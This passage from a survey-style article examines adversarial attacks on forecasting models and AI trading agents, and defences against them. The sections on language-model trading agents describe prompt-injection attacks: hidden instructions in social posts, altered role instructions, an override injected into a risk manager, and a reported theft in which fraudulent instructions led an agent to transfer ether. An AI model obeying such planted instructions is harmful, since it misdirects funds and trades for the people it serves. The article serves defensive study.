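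The signal hardware in the I-SIG study also enforces a minimum and a maximum green time for each approach. False data therefore can't hold a light on green forever or skip the yellow, but the simulated attacks still caused long queues. Chen, Yin and colleagues suggest checking the cars' broadcasts against readings from the vehicle detectors already buried at many stop lines, which an attacker who controls only a car can't change.

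## Financial markets

Price forecasting models use market data that adversaries can influence. Anyone with a trading account can place an order, and other traders' models take it in once the exchange publishes it. This is lawful as long as the trader intends to carry out the trade. Spoofing, which means placing orders to fake supply or demand and cancelling them before they are filled, has been illegal in the United States since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but a spoof order looks like any other when it arrives. An attacker can also profit directly from manipulation by trading the same stock.

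### Why the sign matters more than the error

Suppose a share costs \$100.00 and a model forecasts \$100.05, so a trader who follows the forecast buys. An attack that lowers the forecast to \$99.95, a change of 0.1%, makes the trader sell instead. The table shows what happens if the price then rises to \$100.20 and the trader deals in 1,000 shares either way, selling borrowed shares if necessary.

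| Forecast | Error | Trade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$100.05 (no attack) | \$0.15 | Buy | \$200 gain |
| \$99.95 | \$0.25 | Sell | \$200 loss |
| \$101.05 | \$0.85 | Buy | \$200 gain |

The third forecast has by far the largest error but causes no loss, though it could lose money for a trader who bets more when the forecast is stronger. The second forecast adds only 10 cents to the error but has a decision regret of \$400.

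Forecasts are this close to the current price because price changes are hard to predict. In the test on the SPY fund described earlier, Chronos-2 and a random walk both had one-step errors of about 0.8%. For a \$100 share that is 80 cents, eight times the shift in the example, so a trader couldn't recognise the attack from the error of a single forecast.

### Fooling a model with orders

Researchers first attacked trading models in 2020, using designs older than transformers. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, placed simulated orders in real Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Their models read the order book, which lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell, and condensed each snapshot into a size-weighted average price:

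$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the number of shares offered or sought at price $p_i$, and the sums cover the ten best buying and ten best selling prices. A model used one minute of these averages to predict whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later.

An order can move this average without a trade. If buyers want 1,000 shares at \$9.00 and sellers offer 1,000 at \$9.02, the average is \$9.01. Another order to buy 1,000 shares at \$9.00 lowers it to about \$9.007.

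The first attack used the model's gradient to choose orders worth at most \$100,000 in total. The table shows how often the Ford models were right. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | No attack | Random orders | Chosen orders | Average value of chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | \$26,808 |
| Fully connected network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | \$24,055 |
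| LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | \$10,340 |

The random orders did much less damage than the chosen ones, even with a budget of over \$2 million. Across the three stocks, an attacker needed between about \$5,000 and \$54,000 to place the chosen orders, but the average cost was under \$1 before fees. Few orders go through within a minute, and the shares an attacker did buy were about as likely to gain value as to lose it. Nvidia was hard to attack because its shares cost about \$180 each at the time, so even a one-share change to an order was large.

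This attacker knew the model and could see the whole minute in advance. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also computed one fixed sequence of orders from past data and used it on new data and other models. A sequence computed on the fully connected network changed 40% of the LSTM's correct predictions to the attacker's choice, with orders that made up less than 1% of the book. Little more than a third of the LSTM's predictions had been correct before the attack. This success suggests that the LSTM's apparent resistance to the first attack came from a masked gradient, as with TimeMoE.

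The simulation leaves out other traders' reactions to the false orders. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) object that a busy order book can change completely before the attacker has finished, which would limit the method to thinly traded stocks. Heavily traded Ford was easier to attack than Nvidia in the simulation, but the objection can't be tested without those reactions. The simulation also gives the cost of the orders but doesn't estimate what the attacker would earn.

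### Falsifying the price feed

Nehemya and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter the prices a trader receives rather than the order book, such as a dishonest broker or someone who has compromised one. They trained three networks (fully connected, convolutional and recurrent) to read 25 minutes of prices and predict whether a stock would be higher or lower five minutes later. The networks were right 66 to 68% of the time. That accuracy would be very profitable if it held up in live trading, so the networks are better seen as test cases than as examples of what firms use.

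Because the market would move before an attacker could find the best change to live prices, the researchers computed a single pattern in advance. They used 120 samples taken on three days in January 2018 and added the pattern to prices from the following six weeks. It changed prices by about 0.02%, or 4 cents on a \$141 share. With the pattern added, more than 92% of predictions on average were "increase", although the stocks rose in only half the test cases. Random changes of the same size shifted the share of "increase" predictions by no more than 2 percentage points on average.

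Patterns computed on one network worked on the others 93 to 95% of the time. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this to the data-preparation code the three networks shared, so traders who build on the same open-source software could be vulnerable to the same attack. The effect tended to fade over the weeks and was weakest in a week when the market fell sharply.

Adversarial training worked poorly as a defense. When attacked examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the attack still succeeded about 70% of the time, and accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. That loss of about 10 points matters because a trading model is worth running only if it beats chance.

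The attacker in this study needs no capital for orders but needs access to the feed, which is probably harder to get. The study gives no estimate of profit because it doesn't price that access or turn the false predictions into trades.

### Steering the trend

Standard attacks aim for a large error, which may be useless to someone who wants others to buy. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, attacked the slope of the forecast instead, by minimising

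$$\text{loss} = c\,e^{-t\,d\,m}$$

where $m$ is the slope, $t$ is $+1$ for a rising trend and $-1$ for a falling one, and $c$ and $d$ are positive constants. The loss shrinks as the forecast tilts the way the attacker wants. One version measures the slope between the first and last points of the forecast, and the other uses the line of best fit.

The target was N-HiTS, which isn't a transformer. It combines fully connected networks that process a series at several time scales. Luszczynski trained it on daily prices of 360 large American companies to predict 20 days of prices from the previous 100. The white-box attacker could change each price by up to 2% of the stock's median price. The table gives averages for 72 other stocks.

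| Attack | MAE | Slope, first to last point | Slope, line of best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| Standard attack on the error | 3.38 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| Upward, first to last point | 2.26 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Upward, line of best fit | 2.49 | 0.054 | 0.050 |

The standard attack raised the mean absolute error (MAE) by 57% but barely changed the trend. The first slope attack doubled the trend but raised MAE by only 5%. Measuring MAE alone would therefore make the standard attack look more harmful, although the slope attack is worse for a trader.

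However, the slopes describe a 200-day curve that Luszczynski built by averaging overlapping 20-day forecasts. A trader would act on a single forecast, and the averages don't show how far any one forecast tilted. The attack also altered daily prices of well-known companies, which anyone can check against a second source. A neural network trained to spot the altered series was 52 to 56% accurate, little better than guessing, but it had no second source to check against.

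### The missing tests on transformers

Almost none of this evidence concerns transformers that forecast prices. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, describes an attack on stock forecasting, but it targeted LSTM and convolutional models. Feng and colleagues mention the stock market as a use for forecasting, but none of the six datasets they used to test PatchTST contains prices. The exchange-rate test by Liu, Jiang and colleagues comes closest, but it didn't measure how many trades would have changed direction.

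Nobody has published how often an attack on Chronos-2 or TimesFM would flip the sign of a predicted return, or what it would cost a trader. This would be fairly easy to measure, since the model weights and price histories are public. There is no particular reason to expect transformers to resist such attacks better than the older models, because transformer forecasts also lie close to the current price.

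### When a language model makes the trade

Language models are also transformers, and many systems now use them to trade. A trading agent reads prices, news and social media, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold. It may never produce an explicit forecast, so researchers measure an attack by changed decisions or lost money instead of forecast error. Attackers can also use false news stories, which they can write without computing the model's gradients.

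Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, replayed a month of prices for about 100 Nasdaq stocks to two kinds of agent, one that chose freely which tools to use and one that followed fixed steps. Each started with \$5,000. The agent that chose its own tools returned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% with false stories mixed in. When it had news, real or false, it put up to 80% of its money into one stock, so the false stories led to large, misplaced bets.

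Falsified account records did the most damage. Yan and colleagues told the fixed-step agent at every step that it still held a stock, so it kept selling, built up a large bet against a rising market and lost 61% of its money. They told the other agent that it held none of a stock, so it kept buying, and its return rose to 9.8% because the stock happened to go up. They say the fixed-step agent coped well with false news, but its return in that test was 5.8%, against 0.9 to 1.0% for the clean runs in their other tests. The runs evidently weren't comparable, so the claim has little support.

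Many newer systems divide the work among several language models. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (August 2026), Na, Wang and colleagues attacked one role at a time in a system built on GPT-4.1 that traded four technology stocks and bitcoin over the first quarter of 2026. The table shows how often the attack produced the order the attacker wanted on days when the system would otherwise have chosen differently.

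| Role attacked | Means | To force a sale | To force a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | False articles, 10% of the total | 22% | 19% |
| Social media analyst | Hidden instructions in 10% of posts | 30% | 24% |
| Researcher | Altered instructions | 42% | 53% |
| Trader | Altered instructions | 18% | 14% |
| Risk manager | Override added to its input | 96% | 99% |

The risk manager made the final decision, so an attacker who controlled it could ignore the other roles. An outsider can carry out only the first two attacks, and the others require access to the system itself. Na and colleagues therefore warn against reading the table as a ranking of the roles.

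The success rate of an attack is a poor guide to the damage, just as forecast error is a poor guide to regret. The typical successful attack on the risk manager changed a decision but not the final value of a \$100,000 portfolio, because an order to sell has no effect on an agent that holds no shares. The average loss per attempt was \$43. The attack on the trader made money on average because of a few lucky days.

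Majority voting among three analysts protected against false news only when the honest analysts agreed. With voting, false news forced a sale on 0.7% of days, versus 5.6% when one central agent decided, but it forced a purchase on 44% of days. On about as many days, at least one honest analyst already wanted to buy, so the attacker needed only one more vote.

Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, used a cruder method that September. They fed negative posts about Apple to agents running on the older model GPT-4o mini, and used prices from November 2021. Once 30% of the posts the system read were false, its return for the month fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. Posts with a random mix of opinions did not cause a similar drop.

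The drop was 5 to 6 points for a single agent that read everything itself, but at most 1.3 points when one model argued for buying and another for selling before a third decided. The same pattern appeared with a second language model. Sua and colleagues also report falls of about 6 in the Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by its volatility, but an annualised ratio based on one month of trading is too unstable to be very informative. The study covers one stock and assumes that the posts get past any filter. Sua and colleagues note that in a long bear market, a negative campaign may match the facts and have quite different effects.

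### One headline and 400 agents

A false story becomes a problem for the whole market if many agents read it at once. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) asked three language models what they would do with 300 shares after an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position.

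The researchers then simulated a market for one stock with a true value of \$100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, using the probabilities measured in the first test. Other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price fell below \$100. If someone sells $r$ shares a second, the price should therefore settle about $r/80$ dollars below \$100, where buying matches selling.

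This rule of thumb explains most of the result. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second, which should lower the price by \$2.50, and the simulated fall was 2.6%. The 400 agents together hold the same 120,000 shares but sell them within four minutes, or 500 a second, which should lower the price by about \$6. The average fall was around 9.6% because the orders arrived in bursts and each order moved the price more as trading became volatile.

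Without agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. It caused a crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more. An attacker who had sold the stock short beforehand would have profited without compromising any agents.

The result depends on the agents acting at nearly the same time. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. The simulated stock was also thinly traded. In a market five times as deep, a crash took about 1,500 agents, which Wang and Saxena put at roughly 1% of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. Those accounts don't all hold the same stock or use the same model, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

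### Crashes, hoaxes and spoofing in real markets

None of the best-known market episodes involved a computed attack on a forecaster, but they show how false data and automatic selling can disrupt markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. The joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced this "flash crash", which involved no false data, to a fund group that was selling 75,000 stock index futures, worth about \$4.1 billion. Its program based its selling rate on recent trading volume, regardless of price. As other firms passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster.

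The false tweet of April 2013 is closer to the simulated headline. Hackers used the Associated Press's account to report explosions at the White House, and American shares briefly lost \$136 billion. Wang and Saxena blame automated systems that acted on a single source, though people were reading the tweet too. When they showed the original tweet to Gemini, it sold in 28% of cases and often recognised the hoax. When they replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96%. An agent's response to a famous hoax is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

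An earlier hoax was carried out for profit. In 2000, someone who had sold short the stock of the technology company Emulex forged a press release that cut the company's market value by \$2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

Spoofing is the real-world counterpart of the order-book attack, and Goldblum and colleagues found that their algorithm rediscovered patterns that human spoofers use. In 2016, the British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in a US court to spoofing and wire fraud. US authorities said his orders had added to the selling pressure on the day of the flash crash. In 2020, the CFTC ordered JPMorgan to pay \$920 million for years of spoofing in metals and government bond futures. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier research that found spoofing is profitable, destabilises the market and is more likely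 in busy periods. The spoofers in these cases were trying to mislead other traders in general, and nobody has shown that they exploited a weakness in a particular model.

Attackers have also targeted AI trading agents directly. Na and colleagues cite a March 2025 theft in which fraudulent instructions, rather than a false forecast, reportedly led an agent to transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet.

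### What trading costs, competition and halts can stop

Trading costs protect a forecaster's user a little. If buying and later selling a share costs 4 cents in total, trading makes sense only when the forecast differs from the current price by more than 4 cents. In the example at \$100.00, to turn a purchase into a sale, an attacker would have to move the forecast from above \$100.04 to below \$99.96, a shift of more than 8 cents. But lowering a forecast of \$100.05 by one cent would be enough to cancel the purchase.

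Trading costs also limit what the attacker can earn. Suppose buyers bid \$99.99 and sellers ask \$100.01. An attacker who buys at \$100.01, tricks a victim's model into buying and then sells at the new bid profits only if the victim's purchase raises the bid by more than 2 cents. Flipping one small trader's orders won't move the price that far, so these attacks pay best against a large trader or many small ones that share a model. Most of the studies here leave these costs out, including those by Yan and colleagues and by Na and colleagues, which ran their agents without fees.

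Competitors reduce the damage from an attack when they trade against a false price. In Wang and Saxena's simulation with 200 agents, doubling the number of shares that other traders bought at a given discount cut the crash rate from 93% to zero. With 400 agents, the market still crashed every time. Competition also pushes firms to keep their models secret and update them often, so an attack computed last month may no longer work. Firms that share software or data lose much of this protection.

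Exchanges pause trading when prices move too far. In 2010, the fall in the futures ended after an automatic five-second pause. American exchanges have since added a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the version Wang and Saxena simulated, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the past five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The trading pause didn't start in any of 300 simulated runs with the false headline, because the agents sold over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. The pause worked better in a sudden crash like that of 2010. In simulations of such a crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3% without the pause and to 12.9% with it. A pause doesn't protect against a 0.1% change in a forecast that reverses one firm's trade.

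A trader can set a tighter limit than an exchange. When the simulated agents' orders froze for ten minutes after any unusually sharp drop, without waiting for the language model, the average fall after the headline shrank from about 9.6% to 1.1%. The rule also caused some false alarms, stopping the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average in a calm hour and the Gemini agents 2.4 times.

One common limit, the stop-loss order, made the crashes far worse. It sells a position automatically once the position has lost a set amount. With a stop-loss at 3%, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price down by more than half, as each round of sales triggered the next. A rule that stopped losing agents from trading, without selling their shares, caused no such collapse.

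## Defences in the model and its data supply

An operator can train a forecaster on attacked data, average its forecasts over copies of the input with random noise added, check the input for signs of tampering, or repair input that looks false. These four defences deal with readings that have already arrived. Operators can also protect the readings before they reach the model, which helps with any model.

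### Training on attacked data

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. For each batch of examples, they search for the most damaging change within a budget $S$, then adjust the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered windows:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner search is usually PGD. With ten steps per batch, training takes about eleven times as much computing as usual.

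If $L$ is the absolute error, the inner maximum for the linear forecaster with 96 readings is $|y - w\cdot x| + \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, so adversarial training penalises the total size of the weights. That total is 2 in the example, which gives the worst case of 40 MW. A plain average of the 96 readings has a total of 1, the smallest possible for weights that add up to 1, and a worst case of 20 MW. But a plain average predicts almost the same demand at 3 a.m. as at 6 p.m. Adversarial training makes the forecast respond less to the readings, and beyond some point this reduces accuracy.

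In published tests on electricity data, adversarial training only slightly reduced accuracy on clean data. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) trained an LSTM to forecast one household's daily electricity use, on data scaled from 0 to 1. An iterative gradient attack raised its root mean squared error from about 0.076 to between 0.129 and 0.458, depending on the attack budget. After training on attacked copies of the data, the error was 0.095 under attack and 0.080 on clean data. Krishan and colleagues used the same attack methods for training and testing, so the result doesn't show how accurate the model would be under a different attack. The loss of accuracy can also be much larger. The stock predictors of Nehemya and colleagues lost about ten points.

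Anand and Pappas trained their state-space forecaster against attacks that stay below an alarm threshold. One alarm used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds the readings. A poor reconstruction suggests tampering. The other alarm used the forecast error. For one customer's electricity use, the table compares training against these two kinds of attack with ordinary adversarial training, which caps the attack's size.

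| Attacks used in training | Clean MAE | Size of test attack | MAE under attack | MAE per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | – | – | – |
| Capped in size | 46.4 | 397 | 154 | 0.39 |
| Limited by the autoencoder alarm | 46.4 | 634 | 225 | 0.35 |
| Limited by the forecast-error alarm | 46.2 | 236 | 108 | 0.46 |

The reported improvement of "up to 10%" is the drop in error per unit of attack from 0.39 with one kind of adversarial training to 0.35 with another (about 9% before rounding). The model with the lower ratio had the higher actual error because it faced a larger attack. The table doesn't give the error under attack for a model without adversarial training, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training helped overall.

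Results on three other datasets include that comparison. Training cut the error under attack by 5% on San Francisco traffic, 16% on river flow and 3% on US births. Clean error rose by 6% on the traffic data. On river flow it fell by 31%, but the error added by the attack rose from 1.4 to 2.8, so most of the 16% reduction came from better forecasting in general rather than from resistance to attack.

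*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) tests several defences on a recurrent model that forecasts ten related series together. To change the forecast for a target series, the attacker alters only the other series. For adversarial training, a second network learns which series to alter. The table shows a quantile-based error (lower is better) on electricity data, under an attack that chooses which series to alter partly at random.

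| Limit on altered series | No defence | Noise added in training | Smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.574 | 0.458 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.914 | 0.842 | 0.928 | 0.527 |
| 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

Adversarial training worked best against the broad attacks, where it cut the error by 37 to 42%. It did worse than no defence against attacks on one or three series. An operator should therefore train against the number of sensors an attacker could plausibly reach, then test with both fewer and more sensors. With a closed model such as TimeGPT, the customer can't do this because only the vendor can change the weights.

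### What a guarantee on a forecast means

Adversarial training gives no limit on what an untried attack could do. Randomized smoothing can give one. The operator adds random noise to the input window many times, runs the forecaster on each noisy copy and averages the results:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+e)\big], \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If an attacker shifts the window slightly, the noisy copies of the old and new windows overlap heavily, so the averages can't differ much. Liu, Park and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for forecasts given as probability distributions. The probability that the forecast lies below any given level changes by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|/\sigma$, where $d$ is the number of series and $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

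With ten series and noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 200$ MW, an attacker who changes 96 readings of one series by 1 MW each produces a perturbation of size $\|\delta\| = \sqrt{96} \approx 9.8$ MW, which can move the probability by at most 15 percentage points. If the attacker changes each reading by 20 MW, the bound rises to 310 points, which is useless because a probability can't move by more than 100. Comparing the two noise distributions directly gives a tighter bound of $2\Phi(\|\delta\|/2\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, but this still allows a change of 38 points. The guarantee also doesn't directly cover the version tested, because it assumes noise of the same size on every reading and the experiments used noise proportional to each reading.

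Operators would find a limit in megawatts easier to use. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive one for a model with a single numerical output. The smoothed forecast stays within a tolerance $\tau$ of its clean value for every change of length up to

$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\tau^2}{C}\right)}$$

where $C$ is the variance of the model's output under the noise. For the linear forecaster with noise of 20 MW, $C$ is about 16.7. With a tolerance of 10 MW, $R$ is $20\sqrt{\ln 7} \approx 28$ MW. The forecast is therefore certain to move by less than 10 MW if the attacker changes one reading by up to 28 MW, or all 96 by up to 2.8 MW each.

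This radius is conservative because the formula uses only the variance. Zhang and Frank get a larger radius by also measuring the gradient of the smoothed model. For the linear forecaster, their method gives the exact radius of 49 MW, or 5 MW on every reading.

Certifying the original budget of 20 MW per reading takes much more noise. With noise of 20 MW, the variance formula allows a shift of more than $10^{21}$ MW. With noise of 200 MW, it allows 52 MW, reasonably close to the true worst case of 40 MW. A linear forecaster loses nothing at this level because the noise averages out, but a transformer would have to use readings with a typical error of 40% of the load.

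Each guarantee covers one output, so a 48-hour forecast needs 48 of them. It limits how far the forecast moves, not how wrong it is, so a forecast that is 900 MW too low can still have an excellent certificate. *TrajRS* (2026), which applies smoothing to predicted pedestrian paths, does certify closeness to the true path, but the calculation needs that path, so it can assess a model on past data but can't check a live forecast. Zhang and Frank tested their method on the rotation of handwritten digits, and nobody seems to have applied it to a transformer forecaster.

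Smoothing doesn't necessarily reduce the damage. It doesn't change a linear forecaster, so the worst case stays the same. In the electricity table above, it did worse than no defence against attacks on one series and on five. Liu, Park and colleagues found that, under their simpler, non-random attack, its error was within 5% of the error from adding noise in training alone, so the averaging contributed little. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) reports better results for single series, where smoothing without retraining helped in most cases against moderate and large attacks, though it sometimes slightly increased the damage from small ones.

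Randomized smoothing's guarantee holds for any model but is useful only if the forecasts change little when noise is added to the input. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), that usually requires training with noise, which adds computation and lowers clean accuracy. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness. An operator with its own copy of a small model can easily run 1,000 forecasts on noisy inputs overnight. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a TimeGPT plan that charged \$99 for 10,000 queries, so a smoothed forecast made from 1,000 queries would cost about \$10.

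For some networks, the output error can be bounded exactly without adding noise. *Analytical Verification of Performance of Deep Neural Network Based Time-Synchronized Distribution System* (2023) finds the largest output error by solving an optimisation problem in which the inputs can vary only within the permitted error of the grid's sensors. The method relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear, so, like the exact calculation in *E2E-AT*, it doesn't apply directly to transformers.

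### Comparing forecasts from shortened inputs

A detector leaves the model alone and tries to recognise false input. Ma and colleagues use the fact that foundation models accept windows of different lengths. An attacker tunes the changes to one full window, and they may stop working together if some of the readings are missing. The check has four steps:

1. Split a window of 480 hourly readings into the odd-numbered and the even-numbered ones, 240 each.
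2. Run the forecaster on both halves.
3. Compute the correlation between the two forecasts.
4. Raise an alarm if the correlation is below a threshold set on clean data, such as 0.915.

The operator can also take every third or fourth reading and compare the resulting three or four forecasts. This check doesn't require examples of attacks or access to the model's weights, and it alters the forecast only if it raises an alarm.

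The check missed between 0 and 8.7% of attacked windows and wrongly flagged between 0 and 7.2% of clean ones across TimeGPT, TimesFM and Time-LLM on three energy datasets. It also caught 99% of PGD attacks on TimesFM, which had raised the model's MAE from 0.257 to 0.665. About 30% of the attacks it missed did no harm, but one missed attack tripled the error. Some of the tests were small, and in a test with 66 clean windows, a single false alarm is 1.5%.

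False alarms matter more than these rates suggest because attacks are rare. On data from northern Illinois, the check flagged 3.9% of clean windows for TimesFM, which is almost one false alarm a day for a forecast that runs every hour. If one window in 1,000 is under attack, only about one alarm in 40 is real.

The check can also miss an attack that raises every reading by the same percentage. If the increase is 4%, a model that scales its input as PatchTST does gives two forecasts that are both 4% too high, and their correlation doesn't change. Anand and Pappas used this crude attack, but Ma and colleagues don't test it.

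In tests, an adaptive threshold that adds each accepted window to the reference data and drops the oldest reduced the share of missed attacks by one to three percentage points. However, a patient attacker could gradually lower this threshold with a series of windows that each just pass.

### An attack or a heatwave

A heatwave raises demand in odd and even hours alike, so the shortened forecasts should still agree and the check probably won't raise a false alarm. For the same reason, it misses a uniform false increase. Detectors that compare new readings with past ones can mistake genuine extremes for attacks. An autoencoder trained on ordinary summers will reconstruct a record-breaking day poorly and trigger an alarm. If the operator raises the threshold to avoid that, an attacker can make larger changes undetected just when the grid has the least spare capacity.

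A detector that uses only demand data can't always tell a real heatwave from a faked one, because an attacker can copy the readings from a past heatwave. A thermometer can show whether the weather is hot, if the attacker doesn't control it too. For electricity, the operator can also check whether power plants are producing more.

A false alarm does more harm in a heatwave than on an ordinary day. If demand is 15% above normal and the system replaces the readings it flags as suspicious with typical ones, the forecast will be far too low, and the operator will cause the same shortage an attacker would want.

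### Detection, repair and audit

An alarm alone leaves the operator without a usable forecast, so *Detect, Repair and Audit*, the November 2026 defence for virtual power plants, also tries to recover the true readings. It screens household data at local control centres, repairs the windows it rejects, and keeps records for investigators.

The detector has six small models, each using different evidence. One uses the time and date, and two use summary statistics of forecasts. Two more compare the readings in the later part of the window with a forecast made from the earlier part alone. The sixth tests whether smoothing or splitting the window changes the verdict. A coordinating model combines the six scores and accepts or rejects the window. Reinforcement learning trains all seven models together, with penalties for missed attacks, false alarms and computing time.

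The best version of the detector, built around Time-LLM, was the only one with an F1 score above 0.91 in all six combinations of dataset and attack. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are real and the share of attacks caught. Other versions fell to 0.78 on some datasets. When half the windows are attacked, as in the dataset of individual customers, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67, so 0.78 is a weak result.

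The reinforcement learning added little, since an ordinary neural network given the same evidence scored 0.951 and the full system scored 0.965. The false alarm rate was 2.2%, or 220 false alarms a day for 10,000 homes with one forecast a day each.

For repair, a wavelet transform separates each rejected window into a slow trend and four layers of finer detail. The system shrinks every detail value $d$ towards zero:

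$$d' = \text{sign}(d)\,\max(|d| - \lambda,\, 0)$$

With $\lambda = 5$, a detail of 8 becomes 3 and a detail of 4 becomes 0. The system chooses $\lambda$ for each layer by finding the most similar clean window in the same customer's history and picking the values that bring the repaired window closest to it. If no past window is similar enough, it skips the repair and uses a persistence forecast, which carries earlier values forward.

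Repair cut the input error by 35 to 83%, but every repaired input still had an error above 1.5, on a scale where replacing every reading with the window's true mean would give an error of 1. The 83% cut took the error from 11.5 to 1.9. After repair, TimesFM's forecasts were 9 to 45% closer to the clean forecast, and Time-LLM's were 39 to 89% closer.

The results also depend on having a good match in the customer's history.

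| Condition | Input error removed | Repairs that worsened the forecast | Rejected windows repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same season | 61.8% | 2.1% | 94.2% |
| Different season | 42.8% | 8.4% | 72.6% |
| Rare event | 29.4% | 9.7% | 55.1% |

The repair is weakest during heatwaves because they are rare, and that is when a false forecast would be most dangerous. The method also keeps the slow trend by design, so it would leave a uniform 4% increase in place.

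For the audit, a language model agent (Claude Code) reads equipment logs and reports possible attacks to a person, who decides what to do. It must cite the log lines behind each report. In a simulated grid, the agent found 14 of 18 attacks with 5 false alarms in 30 days, while fixed rules found 11 with 8 false alarms. The agent caught all 7 attacks that sent malicious commands but only 2 of the 4 that falsified measurements, which matter most to a forecaster. This test was separate from the forecasting tests, so nobody has yet followed one attack through the whole system.

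Each input window also gets an identifier and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the data. Investigators can then trace a market bid back to the readings behind it. The hash can reveal edits made after the readings arrived, but a reading that was false on arrival still gets a valid hash.

### Whether 16 milliseconds matters

In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, detection and repair took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst, on a workstation with a powerful graphics card. The paper compares these times with the 16-millisecond limit in IEEE 1646, a standard for communication in electrical substations. That limit makes sense for messages that control equipment, but even for those, the worst case leaves only 1.5 milliseconds to send them.

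A demand forecast has no 16-millisecond deadline. The system was tested on hourly data, and a day-ahead forecast could wait several minutes without harm. That is enough time to run a second model, compute hundreds of smoothed forecasts or ask a person to look at the readings. Speed is still useful when there are thousands of meters to screen, but an operator shouldn't reject a better check because it takes longer than 16 milliseconds.

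### Tests that ignore the defence

A defence changes the attacker's problem. If an old attack stops working, that shows only that the old solution no longer fits.

Suppose every fourth weight in the linear forecaster is negative, and the operator replaces each reading with a four-hour average. The original attack adds 20 MW to three readings and subtracts 20 MW from the fourth. Averaging reduces the change to 10 MW on each reading, so the forecast moves by 10 MW instead of 40. A tester who tried only this attack would report that the defence removes 75% of the damage. But an attacker who knows about the averaging can add 20 MW to every reading and move the forecast by 20 MW, so the real improvement is 50%. The defence also has a serious drawback, because the defended model is now little more than a plain average of the last four days.

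An adaptive attack includes the defence in the search. Against a detector with suspicion score $D$, the tester looks for

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) - \lambda\, D(x+\delta)$$

and tries several values of $\lambda$. If the defence transforms the input, the search has to run through that step as well. If it makes random choices, the search has to average over them.

Ma and colleagues describe two of their tests as adaptive, but neither uses an attack that tries to keep the forecasts from shortened windows similar. In one test, the defender varies how it shortens the window and which forecasts it compares, so that the attacker can't predict the choice. Their example has only 63 combinations of forecasts to compare, few enough for an attacker to account for them all. The other test uses an attack that alters 40% of the readings. This attack was slightly easier to detect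 than the standard one because it needs larger changes to each reading.

*Detect, Repair and Audit* assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its exact settings. The two attacks in its tests don't use that knowledge. Both defences were also tested on windows attacked one at a time, which Su and colleagues consider unrealistic for an attacker who alters a stored record.

Anand and Pappas give their attacker the alarm threshold, but the search stops at the first step that would set off the alarm. A stronger search would look for a way around it. Zhang's test of VetTraffic, the detector for road sensors, goes further by having the attacker minimise suspicion directly. A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that a defence works, but it is far better evidence than a high detection rate against attackers who don't know the detector exists.

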